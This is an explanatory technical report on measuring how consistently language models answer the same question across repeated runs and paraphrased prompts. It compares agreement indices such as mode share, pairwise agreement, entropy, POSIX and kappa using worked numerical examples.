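# Self-consistency indices for language models across varied prompts

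## What the index is meant to measure

A self-consistency index is a single number that measures how much a language model's answers agree when it is asked the same question many times, usually in several phrasings. Calculating it doesn't require an answer key because it depends only on which answers match. Researchers have proposed several such indices, but none is standard, partly because they are not all meant to measure the same thing.

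Self-consistency matters in practice because models now label social media posts, grade other models' work and fill in questionnaires, often in one run with one prompt. If a slightly different instruction would have produced a different label, any result that depends on that label is unreliable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues in which 31% of hypotheses tested with model-made labels led to incorrect conclusions under changes of model and prompt.

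### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, describes this step as a conditional probability. The network takes in the prompt and whatever it has already written, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then either draws a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, or takes the most likely one. The new token joins the context and the step repeats, so one unlikely draw early in a long answer can change the rest of the answer.

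Temperature controls how much a model's sampled outputs vary. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. These probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Five runs would all match about a third of the time at temperature 1 and about three quarters of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always chooses that token.

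Setting the temperature to 0 often does not end the variation, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, with some caution, that in theory it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server, affects the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce very slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

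Whether a difference that small matters depends on how close the competing tokens were in probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several kinds of graphics processor and found a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for llama3.1-8b, both small models. Those shares count any change in wording, so the answers themselves changed at most that often. The effect on answers need not be trivial, though. Messing also cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which infrastructure alone gave accuracy at temperature 0 a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

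A second reason not to rely on greedy decoding is that, as Messing points out, it hides a model's uncertainty without removing any. A model that assigns 51% probability to A and 49% to B gives the same answer under greedy decoding as one that assigns 99% to A.

Users may not be able to choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 (released October 7, 2026) can return an error. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user who asked GPT-5-nano for a temperature of 0.1 was told that the model supports only the default value of 1. For models like these, an evaluator has to accept the spread the provider sets.

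All of this happens with the prompt held fixed. Rephrasing the prompt changes the distribution the model draws from, even at temperature 0, because the network computes its probabilities from a context that includes the prompt. The change may be tiny, or it may make B the most likely answer instead of A. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a large shift in models that look at frames of a task in progress and score how far it has advanced against a written instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten calls with an identical instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction.

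That ordering doesn't always hold. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift*, altering the input at temperature 0 raised the share of distinct outputs to 57% and 27% for the two models, but raising the temperature alone to 0.7 made nearly every run produce a different output. It compared text while the other study compared scores, which probably explains much of the contrast. Still, it isn't safe to assume in advance which source of variation is larger for a given model and task.

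### Two meanings of "varied prompts"

Testing a model's consistency on "50 varied prompts" could mean asking one question in 50 ways or asking 50 different questions once each. The difference is easy to miss because both designs produce a score between 0 and 1.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) takes the first route. It generates a set of paraphrases of one prompt, greedily decodes a response to each, and records the fraction of responses that match the most common one. It then averages that fraction over a data set. It calls the property it measures "self-agreement under paraphrase".

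Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, takes the second. He draws prompts from a task domain, such as a set of items that each need a yes or no answer, and sends each prompt to the model several times unchanged. For each prompt, he estimates how likely a new response is to differ from the model's most probable one, then averages this over the domain. He doesn't compare responses to different prompts, because a model that answered yes to every item would then look perfectly consistent even if it only had a bias towards yes.

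Two hypothetical models show how much the two measures can differ. The first always gives the same response to the same prompt, but on every question it answers yes to three phrasings out of five and no to the other two. Its self-consistency error is zero by Nowak's measure, yet it scores 0.6 on the paraphrase measure. The second model answers yes with probability 0.6 however the question is phrased. Its error by Nowak's measure is 0.4, which is poor for a yes-or-no task, where the worst possible is 0.5. Because the paraphrase measure uses greedy decoding, this model answers yes every time and scores a perfect 1.

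Both designs are valid, but they suit different uses. The paraphrase design suits someone who wants to know whether the model gives the same answer however a question is worded. The domain design suits someone who will run one fixed prompt template over thousands of items and wants to know how many results would change on a second run. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* averages paraphrase scores over many questions, which also describes a domain, but the average still measures consistency under paraphrase.

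### Question, wording, repeat

This report uses three terms to keep these apart. A *question* is one thing asked, whose meaning stays the same however it is phrased. A *wording* is one particular prompt that expresses the question, such as a paraphrase, a template or a layout. A *repeat* is one run of the model on a given wording. Nowak uses one wording per question and several repeats of it. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* uses several paraphrases of each question as wordings, with one repeat of each.

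Other authors have arrived at much the same three levels under other names. Messing's statistical model has items, prompt variants and replications. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of robustness to prompt changes, splits the variation in its scores into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variability.

How an experimenter combines the levels matters as much as naming them. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) ran each question with 10 random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws) on one standard wording, and separately with 30 prompt variants at temperature 0. This design measures each kind of variation, but it cannot show whether answers vary more across seeds under some wordings than others, because it repeats only one wording. Running every wording several times would show this. The study also sensibly recorded the spread over seeds as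 undefined when a model gave fewer than two valid responses to a question, so that a model that declined to answer would not count as perfectly stable.

The requirement that prompts have the same meaning is the fragile part of the scheme. If two prompts differ in meaning, different answers don't show that the model is inconsistent. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. He would treat a switch from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor in the design. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which people call any reformatted prompt "the same question".

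*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of customer-feedback analysis, describes its repeat condition as stricter than prompt perturbation because the prompt, the documents and the provider's configuration are all fixed, so a badly chosen paraphrase cannot explain a changed output.

### The decoding method of the same name

Many readers will know "self-consistency" as a method for improving a model's answers, the meaning Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It samples many reasoning paths at a moderate temperature (0.5 or 0.7 in their experiments) instead of using a single greedy run, then takes a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they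 differ, tend to lead to the same answer more often than faulty ones do.

The gains were large for the time. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Nowak lists a related method, prompt ensembling, which pools responses to different phrasings of the prompt so that the result depends less on any one phrasing.

Voting procedures choose an answer, while an index describes the spread of answers they choose from. The vote discards most of the information about that spread, so a split of 39 to 1 and a split of 21 to 19 give the same winner. Voting also does not make the model's own answers vary any less. The two are linked by the hope that agreement signals correctness, which is an empirical claim about particular models and tasks and is not part of the definition of an index.

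### Accuracy, calibration, reliability, validity

Accuracy is the fraction of answers that are right by an outside standard. Two models can both average 70% on ten questions, one by getting the same seven right on every run, the other by having a 70% chance of getting each one right. Agreement between repeated runs distinguishes these models, even though their average accuracy is the same. High agreement doesn't imply high accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

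Even careful work can mix consistency with accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) and describes them as independent of raw accuracy. Its outcome-consistency metric measures whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing at a task over repeated runs. Computing it requires a definition of success, and an agent that fails with five different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent. The paper's prompt-robustness metric divides accuracy on paraphrased prompts by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that loses ten tasks under paraphrase and gains ten others still scores 1. Both metrics are reasonable, but they measure how stable an agent's success is, while a self-consistency index measures how stable its answers are.

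Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In Rabanser and colleagues' example, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Checking this requires the model's stated confidence and an answer key, and a self-consistency index uses neither. A model might answer A on all twenty runs and report only 60% confidence each time.

"Reliability" has the least settled meaning of these words. Rabanser and colleagues use it broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses similar categories. Both place repeated runs under consistency and paraphrases under robustness, so an index that uses several wordings and repeats each one falls under two of their categories. In psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, "reliability" means only that a test gives repeatable results.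 Whether the test measures what it claims to measure is called validity. Giving someone the same test twice checks test-retest reliability, which corresponds to repeating one wording. Giving them two equivalent versions checks parallel-forms reliability, which corresponds to changing the wording.

The psychological concept of reliability only partly fits language models. Ye and colleagues point out that psychologists treat the person as more or less stable and attribute inconsistent results to the test, whereas with a language model both the test and the model may be unstable. They also report that models often do well on one form of reliability and badly on another. On closed-choice personality tests, models often show high internal consistency, meaning that their answers to related items are consistent with each other, but low parallel-forms reliability, because a small change in the prompt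 changes their answers.

Agreement among a model's answers, however high, does not establish validity. Ye and colleagues describe a study of political opinion surveys by Dominguez-Olmedo and co-authors, in which some models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". Once the researchers corrected for this bias, the responses were uniformly random. If the researchers had not shuffled the options, repeated answers from those models could have looked like settled political opinions.

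### A small data set

The made-up counts below are for one question asked in four wordings, five times each. A, B and C are answer classes, which are groups of replies that count as the same answer even if their text differs, not multiple-choice labels. No column marks the right answer because a self-consistency index does not use one.

| | A | B | C | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
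| Wording 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Wording 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Wording 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

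## Turning a set of answers into one number

The answers in the small data set above were already sorted into classes, but a model returns text. To turn this text into an index, an evaluator extracts the answer from each reply, decides which answers count as the same, measures how well the answers to each question agree, and averages the results over many questions.

Most research has focused on the formula for agreement, but Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that how answers are compared matters more. They replaced only the model that compares two answers in several existing uncertainty scores, which improved the scores in 120 of 126 tests. They trained the replacement themselves, so they were not neutral, but the result is a good reason to look at the comparison before the formula.

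### Extracting the answer

The simplest approach is to make the model mark its answer. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025), a benchmark of paraphrased multiple-choice questions, tells models to put their choice after the prefix "Answer:", where a short program can find it. Answers are harder to extract from free-form replies. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of prompt sensitivity, uses a second language model to help extract final answers from solutions to maths problems. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) sends each long answer back to the model with the question and asks for a one- or two-word version.

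Using an extra model call to extract the answers can add errors. If a model gives the same answer twenty times and the extractor extracts the wrong answer from one reply, a tenth of all pairs of answers will appear to disagree.

Some replies contain no usable answer. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024), which studies how rephrased instructions change a model's classifications, puts such replies in an extra class called "N/A". This keeps the failures in the data, but a model that never answers then gets a perfect consistency score. Dropping the failures can also mislead, since a model that declines eighteen times out of twenty and answers A twice would get a perfect score too. Either way, reports should give the number of invalid replies alongside the index.

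### Deciding which answers count as the same

Exact string matching is enough for fixed labels such as "yes" and "no". Raj and colleagues trace the usual definition of consistency to Elazar and co-authors (2021), who measured the share of answer pairs that match exactly. On free text, exact matching makes a model look less consistent than it is. Raj and colleagues give the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which have the same meaning but no words in common.

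A self-consistency score can count equivalent answers as different even when they are written in formal notation. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six models to translate 15 software requirements into logical formulas, five times each. They counted two formulas as equal only if their structure was identical, ignoring differences in letters and redundant brackets. GPT 5.2 had the lowest self-consistency (0.37) but the highest share of correct translations (0.83). Newcomb and Ochoa attribute this partly to GPT 5.2 writing equivalent formulas in different forms.

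A looser test is mutual entailment. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as the same if each implies the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" They pass each pair to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller network trained to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On answers they had labelled by hand, the method was right 92.7% of the time for one question set and 95.5% for another.

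Hoche and colleagues report much worse results. They gave NLI models 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence with the same content, and the mean similarity was only 0.29. Sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, had the opposite fault. They gave a mean similarity of 0.91 even when two answers differed only in the key fact. An NLI model would tend to make a wordy model look inconsistent, while an encoder could make a model whose answers contradict each other look consistent. The two sets of results are compatible, since Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs and Kuhn and colleagues labelled answers as the model produced them.

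The evaluator can also ask a language model to judge. *VISTA* (2026) asks a small model whether one response entails the other, then repeats the question with the order reversed. It prompts the judge to ignore differences in wording or level of detail. This should help with long and short versions of the same answer, but it also makes the test more lenient. A judge that ignores detail might accept "in the 1930s" and "in 1933" as the same date.

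Comparisons with human judgement haven't shown any one method to be clearly best. *SePer* (2025) reports that an entailment model matched people's judgements of sameness much better than word matching or judges trained for the task, and almost as well as GPT-4. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared three methods with a person's groupings: entailment judged by a language model, entailment judged by an NLI model, and clusters of embeddings. None was best on every measure. It seems safer to label a sample of the actual answers by hand and check the chosen method against those labels than to rely on a general ranking.

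### Numerical answers and broken chains

Most agreement formulas need answers that fall into separate classes. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) points out that this happens only if sameness is an equivalence relation. This requires, among other things, that if X is the same as Y and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z.

Numbers with a tolerance break this rule easily. Suppose a model estimates a distance three times, as 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8 km, and the evaluator accepts differences of up to 0.5. The middle estimate matches both of the others, which do not match each other. The score now depends on how the program forms groups:

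- *VISTA* joins any answers that a chain of matches connects. Under that rule all three estimates agree.
- *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) compares each new answer with one representative of each existing class. If 10.0 arrives first, 10.8 ends up alone and one pair in three agrees. If 10.4 arrives first, all three agree.
- Counting matching pairs directly, without forming classes, gives two out of three.

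The same thing can happen with text when the judge matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. For numbers, rounding to a fixed grid puts each answer in exactly one class, but it can separate close values, such as 10.4 and 10.6 km when rounding to whole kilometres. Where the size of a disagreement matters, a standard deviation is probably more useful than any measure that depends on classes.

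### What right-or-wrong coding hides

If an evaluator uses an answer key to sort answers into just two classes, right and wrong, the score misses any switch between wrong answers. The outcome-consistency metric of Rabanser and colleagues has this limitation. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *POSIX* to measuring prompt sensitivity by changes in accuracy.

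In the running example, suppose the right answer is C, which the model gave once in twenty runs. The other nineteen answers are wrong, 14 of them A and 5 of them B. If we code answers only as right or wrong, 90% of pairs of runs agree, though only 53% gave the same answer. Merging classes can raise agreement but never lower it, so any error from this coding makes the model look more consistent than it is.

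Zhuo and colleagues use this coding in their PromptSensiScore, which is the average difference in correctness between two prompts for the same question. If the twenty answers had come from twenty prompts, the score would be 0.10. They generally regard anything under 0.1 as high robustness, so a model that switches between A and B would be right at that threshold. For tasks without a right answer, they replace correctness with a quality grade between 0 and 1. The same loss occurs there, since two replies with opposite advice can earn the same grade.

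### Measuring agreement within a question

For answers grouped into classes, *n* is the number of answers, *nₖ* is the number in class *k*, and *pₖ* = *nₖ*/*n* is that class's share. The shares in the running example are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

| Measure | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode share | largest pₖ | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Self-consistency error | 1 − largest pₖ | 0.30 |
| Pairwise agreement | Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)] | 202/380 = 0.53 |
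| Answer variance | 1 − Σ pₖ² | 0.445 |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ | 1.08 bits |

*Mode share* is the fraction of answers in the most common class. Nowak uses one minus the mode share as the self-consistency error. If the model answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the error is min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Nowak extends this to several classes with the formula in the table.

*Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the set, without replacement, fall in the same class. Of the 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, class A has 14 × 13 = 182 that match, B has 5 × 4 = 20 and C has none, so pairwise agreement is 202/380 ≈ 0.53. Newcomb and Ochoa used this formula. The result is often lower than people expect. If four of five answers match and the fifth differs, mode share is 0.8 but pairwise agreement is 0.6, because four of the ten pairs include the fifth answer.

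*Answer variance* is the chance that two draws differ when the same answer may be drawn twice. Its complement here, 0.555, is slightly higher than the pairwise agreement of 0.53 because an answer drawn twice always matches itself. The gap shrinks as *n* grows.

*Entropy* gives more weight to rare classes. The single C in the example contributes 0.22 of the 1.08 bits. Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same and highest when they spread evenly. Papers often use natural logarithms, which give smaller numbers for the same data (0.75 here), so entropies from different papers may not be directly comparable. The earlier decision about which answers count as the same can also change the entropy a lot. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, which uses natural logarithms, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all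 three count as different and 0.33 if the first two count as the same.

Mode share depends only on the fraction of answers in the largest class. Suppose the answers to one question split 14 to 6, and the answers to another split 14, 2, 2 and 2. Mode share is 0.70 for both. Entropy is 0.88 bits for the first and 1.36 for the second, and pairwise agreement is 0.56 and 0.49. The difference matters in practice because a single common alternative might mean the question has two reasonable readings, whereas scattered alternatives look more like guessing. With only two classes, the choice of measure matters less because they all rank individual questions in the same order.

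Another advantage of pairwise agreement is that it can work without classes. Raj and colleagues score each pair of answers on a graded similarity scale, instead of as a match or non-match, and average the scores. This works even when answer A resembles B and B resembles C but A does not resemble C. The average is only as good as the similarity scale, though. With the encoders Hoche and colleagues tested, a model that contradicted itself every time could score about 0.9.

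The 0.53 in the table includes both pairs of answers to the same wording and pairs of answers to different wordings. Counting only pairs from different wordings gives cross-wording agreement, a convenient but nonstandard index built from ordinary pairwise agreement.

### POSIX

Some published measures use more than the answers themselves. POSIX, the prompt sensitivity index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, uses the model's probabilities. The model gives one response to each of *N* wordings of a question, so wording *xⱼ* produces response *yⱼ*. The evaluator then looks up how likely each response would have been under every other wording, and computes

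ψ = 1/[N(N − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × | log [ P(yⱼ given xᵢ) / P(yⱼ given xⱼ) ] |

where *Lⱼ* is the number of tokens in the response. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions, and zero means that changing the wording leaves the probabilities alone. The ratio removes the overall scale of a model's probabilities, which makes models comparable, and dividing by length does the same for short and long responses.

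Suppose a one-token answer A has probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another. Greedy decoding returns A both times, so agreement is perfect, but ψ is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Chatterjee and colleagues consider this a strength because they count a change in confidence as sensitivity even when the answer stays the same. But a model that answers yes with probability 0.6 under every wording gets a ψ of zero, even though two sampled answers from it match only 52% of the time. So a low POSIX score is not evidence that a second run will give the same answer.

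The index needs no answer key, but it does need the probability of a chosen text under a chosen prompt, which many commercial services don't provide. Chatterjee and colleagues tested open models. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of wordings, and their sets of 21 prompts require 420 cross-comparisons per question.

POSIX also doesn't group responses into answer classes, and Chatterjee and colleagues accept that two responses with the same meaning but different words can produce a large value. Their multiple-choice tests scored five generated tokens, so some of the measured sensitivity may come from how the model laid out its reply rather than which option it chose.

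### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica and colleagues define two measures for classification tasks. One, *sensitivity*, is the entropy of the answers to one item across many rephrasings of the instructions, divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of available classes. It ranges from 0 to 1 and can be computed without labeled data.

The running example has a sensitivity of 0.68 if the task offers three classes. If it offered 14, as one of Errica and colleagues' data sets does, the same twenty answers would score 0.28. Sensitivities are therefore hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. Errica and colleagues ran each of their 30 rephrasings once, at temperature 0, so most of the spread they recorded came from wording. Using the same formula on repeated runs at a higher temperature would count chance variation as sensitivity.

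Their *consistency* compares two items from the same true class, so it does need labels. It is one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two items' distributions of answers over the rephrasings. If one item has answer shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and another has 0.50, 0.50 and 0, the differences sum to 0.5 and the consistency is 0.75. This is not the usual meaning of consistency in this literature, because the measure compares answers to different questions.

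Sensitivity and consistency are meant to show what to fix. If rephrasing changes the answers in the same way for all items of a class, Errica and colleagues suggest working on the prompt. If items of one class react differently, the problem may lie in the model itself. The two measures seem to carry separate information, since their correlation was −0.03 once the researchers left out cases with sensitivity under 0.05. On a set of scientific abstracts, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 0.043 and a consistency of 0.479, so its answer to each item changed little with rephrasing, but it often gave different answers to items of the same class.

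### XParaCon

Choi's XParaCon measures how much a model's accuracy varies between wordings of the same question. Each question has three wordings, and the model answers each wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi computes the accuracy for each wording, takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages this over all questions and reports the negative base-2 logarithm. Each extra point therefore means that the average standard deviation is half as large. On maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.16, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 0.03. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.92, or about 0.26.

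The measure needs an answer key and, in its published form, multiple-choice questions. Like any measure that codes answers only as right or wrong, it cannot distinguish a model that always repeats one wrong option from a model that switches among four wrong options. Both have a standard deviation of zero. If the standard deviation were zero on every question, the logarithm would have no finite value.

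After Choi trained Llama-3.1-8B on paraphrases, its consistency score on the maths questions rose from 1.92 to 2.32, while its accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.685. Mistral-7B scored 2.73 with an accuracy of only 0.344, well ahead of Llama before this training, but that comparison is less fair. Choi kept only questions on which Llama had been fully correct under one or two of the three wordings, so Llama was almost certain to do badly.

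### A model that answers "B" to everything

A model that picks option B whatever the question has a mode share and pairwise agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0. Errica and colleagues note that a classifier which always predicts one class gets a sensitivity near 0 and a consistency near 1, the best possible values, and that a purely random classifier also gets a consistency near 1, since it spreads its answers in the same way over every item. If all three wordings use the same eight orders of the options, the always-B model has identical accuracy under each, so XParaCon also scores it as perfectly consistent.

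The traditional remedy is to correct for chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which statisticians developed for panels of human raters, is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where *P* is the average pairwise agreement over all questions, and *Pₑ* is the agreement that would arise if every answer came from the model's overall mix of answers, regardless of the question. To get *Pₑ*, pool the answers to all questions, take the share of each class, and add up the squares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when the answers have nothing to do with the question.

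For the model that always answers B, *P* and *Pₑ* are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. A single different answer is enough to make it defined. If the model answers ten questions ten times each and gives 99 Bs and one A, *P* is 0.98 and *Pₑ* is 0.9802. Kappa is then −0.01, because the correction removes all the credit for answering B.

Kappa can also understate a model's consistency. Suppose a spam filter judges 100 messages ten times each. It calls 98 of them "fine" every time and splits evenly on the other two. Raw agreement is 0.99, but kappa is only 0.44, because nearly all the answers are "fine" and chance agreement is already 0.98. If the filter had instead called 49 of those 98 messages "spam" every time, kappa would have been 0.98. A low kappa may therefore reflect a lopsided set of questions rather than inconsistent answers. Reporting raw agreement and the overall mix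 of answers alongside kappa lets a reader tell which it is.

Kappa also needs many questions. For a single question, *Pₑ* comes from the same answers as *P*, so kappa always equals −1/(*n* − 1) unless all the answers match. In the running example that is −0.05, which gives no information about the model. Free text causes a different problem. Answers such as "Paris" and "1933" rarely recur across questions, so chance agreement is close to zero and the correction barely changes the score, except where a stock reply such as "I don't know" is common.

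For multiple-choice questions, a more direct solution is to shuffle the options between runs and record the content of the chosen option instead of its letter. A model that always picks the second of four options will then agree with itself about a quarter of the time, while a model that prefers a particular answer will choose it wherever it appears. Shuffling doesn't help when the answers are fixed labels such as "spam" and "fine", so kappa remains useful there.

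### Averaging over questions

An average over questions can hide large differences in how agreement is distributed. For example, a model with an average pairwise agreement of 0.8 on 100 questions might score near 0.8 on every question, which for twenty answers means a split of roughly 18 to 2. It might instead agree perfectly on 80 questions and give a different answer on every run for the other 20. In the first case, any single answer has about a one-in-ten chance of being in the minority. In the second, four-fifths of the answers are repeatable, and someone could find the rest and check them by hand. Average mode share would separate these two models (about 0.90 against 0.81), but it would give the same score to other pairs of models that differ. Reporting a histogram of the per-question scores, or the share of questions below a stated level, avoids the problem.

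Real data can look like the second case. With one example per class in the prompt, Llama 3 had a low average sensitivity on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, yet Errica and colleagues found a fair number of questions with very high values. They advise against summarising such data with a standard deviation, because the scores are far from a bell curve. When they looked at individual questions under a simpler prompt, the ten most sensitive all concerned dates, such as when the Hindenburg crashed. They then added a sentence telling the model to class dates as numbers. The sensitivity of the Hindenburg question fell from 0.67 to 0.08, and its correct classifications rose from 17 to 29 out of 30. A question about Kennedy's election improved much less, from 10 correct to 15.

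Agreement has to be measured within each question before any averaging. Some studies instead average accuracy over the whole data set for each prompt template and then compare the templates. Zhuo and colleagues show that gains on some questions can then cancel losses on others. The prompt-robustness metric of Rabanser and colleagues has the same flaw.

A simple average also gives every question the same weight. Nowak allows for other weights, which makes sense if some kinds of question will be much more common in use. An evaluator can also weight questions unequally by accident, by pooling all pairs of answers instead of averaging question by question. A question with 20 valid replies then contributes 190 pairs and a question with 5 contributes only 10, so the questions that a model most often failed to answer hardly count.

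## Separating the effect of wording from chance variation

The pairwise agreement of 0.53 in the running example combines pairs of answers to the same wording, which can differ only by chance, with pairs of answers to different wordings, which can also differ because the wording changed. The proportion of each depends on how the evaluator divides the twenty runs among wordings. The same model would score about 0.59 on average with two wordings used ten times each, and about 0.49 with twenty wordings used once each. Because the layout of the experiment alone can change the index by 0.1, the effect of wording needs to be separated from chance variation.

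### Splitting the answer variance

Write *pₖ(w)* for the share of class *k* among the answers to wording *w*. If every wording has the same number of repeats, the pooled share *pₖ* is the average of these shares. The variance of any set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, so for each class

average of pₖ(w)² = pₖ² + variance of pₖ(w)

Adding this up over the classes, subtracting both sides from 1 and rearranging gives

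1 − Σ pₖ² = average over wordings of [1 − Σ pₖ(w)²] + Σ variance of pₖ(w)

The left side is the answer variance of the pooled answers. The first term on the right is the average answer variance within a wording, which is due to chance because the prompt is fixed. The second term is the variance of the class shares between wordings.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Answer variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
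| Wording 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Wording 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Wording 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.09 | 0.1075 | 0.0075 | |

The three variances in the last row add up to 0.205. Adding 0.24 gives the pooled answer variance, 0.445. By this calculation, wording accounts for 46% of the variation (0.205/0.445).

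Ecologists use the same idea when they separate diversity within groups from diversity in the whole pool. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) uses their scales to study how varied models' answers are. It groups answers by model instead of by wording, and one of its measures uses a graded distance between answers instead of a match or mismatch.

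With few repeats, though, the split attributes some of the chance variation to wording. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 under every wording. With four wordings and five repeats of each, the observed shares will still differ between wordings by chance, and the second term averages about 0.07 even though its true value is zero. With one repeat per wording, the first term is always zero, so the formula attributes all the variation to wording.

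### Same-wording and cross-wording agreement

Counting pairs avoids this bias and gives numbers that are easier to interpret. *Same-wording agreement* is the fraction of matching pairs among repeats of one wording. In the example, each wording has five repeats, which make ten pairs. All ten match for wording 1 and six match for each of the others, giving 28 out of 40, or 0.70. *Cross-wording agreement* is the fraction of matching pairs among answers to two different wordings. In the example, 73 of these 150 pairs match, or 0.49.

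The gap between the two agreements, 0.21, is the effect of wording. Both exclude comparisons of an answer with itself, so each has the right value on average even with only two repeats per wording. For the model that ignores wording, the gap averages zero. Someone who runs a prompt again has about a 0.70 chance of getting the same answer, while a colleague who asks the same thing in other words has about a 0.49 chance.

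The gap equals half the average squared distance between the class shares of two wordings, once chance error is removed, so it estimates the variance between wordings. It is close to 0.205 partly by luck, because two errors in that figure nearly cancel. Chance noise in the shares raises it, while measuring the spread around an average of only four wordings lowers it. After correction, the total disagreement of 0.51 splits into 0.30 from chance variation and 0.21 from wording, so wording accounts for 42% of the variation.

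The average can hide a single odd wording. In the example, removing wording 3 leaves same-wording agreement at 0.73 and cross-wording agreement at 0.75, so the whole effect comes from that prompt. The slightly negative gap that remains is sampling error and means that no effect was found. A table of agreement for each pair of wordings would show which wording is odd.

### What high and low values mean together

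If both agreements are high, the model gives the same answer on reruns and under rephrasing, which is what most people mean when they call a model consistent.

High same-wording agreement with low cross-wording agreement means each prompt produces a consistent answer, but different prompts produce different ones. Such a model looks dependable when tested with a single prompt. Taking a majority vote over repeats won't help, since the repeats already agree. The evaluator has to take the vote across wordings instead, or check whether the wordings mean the same thing.

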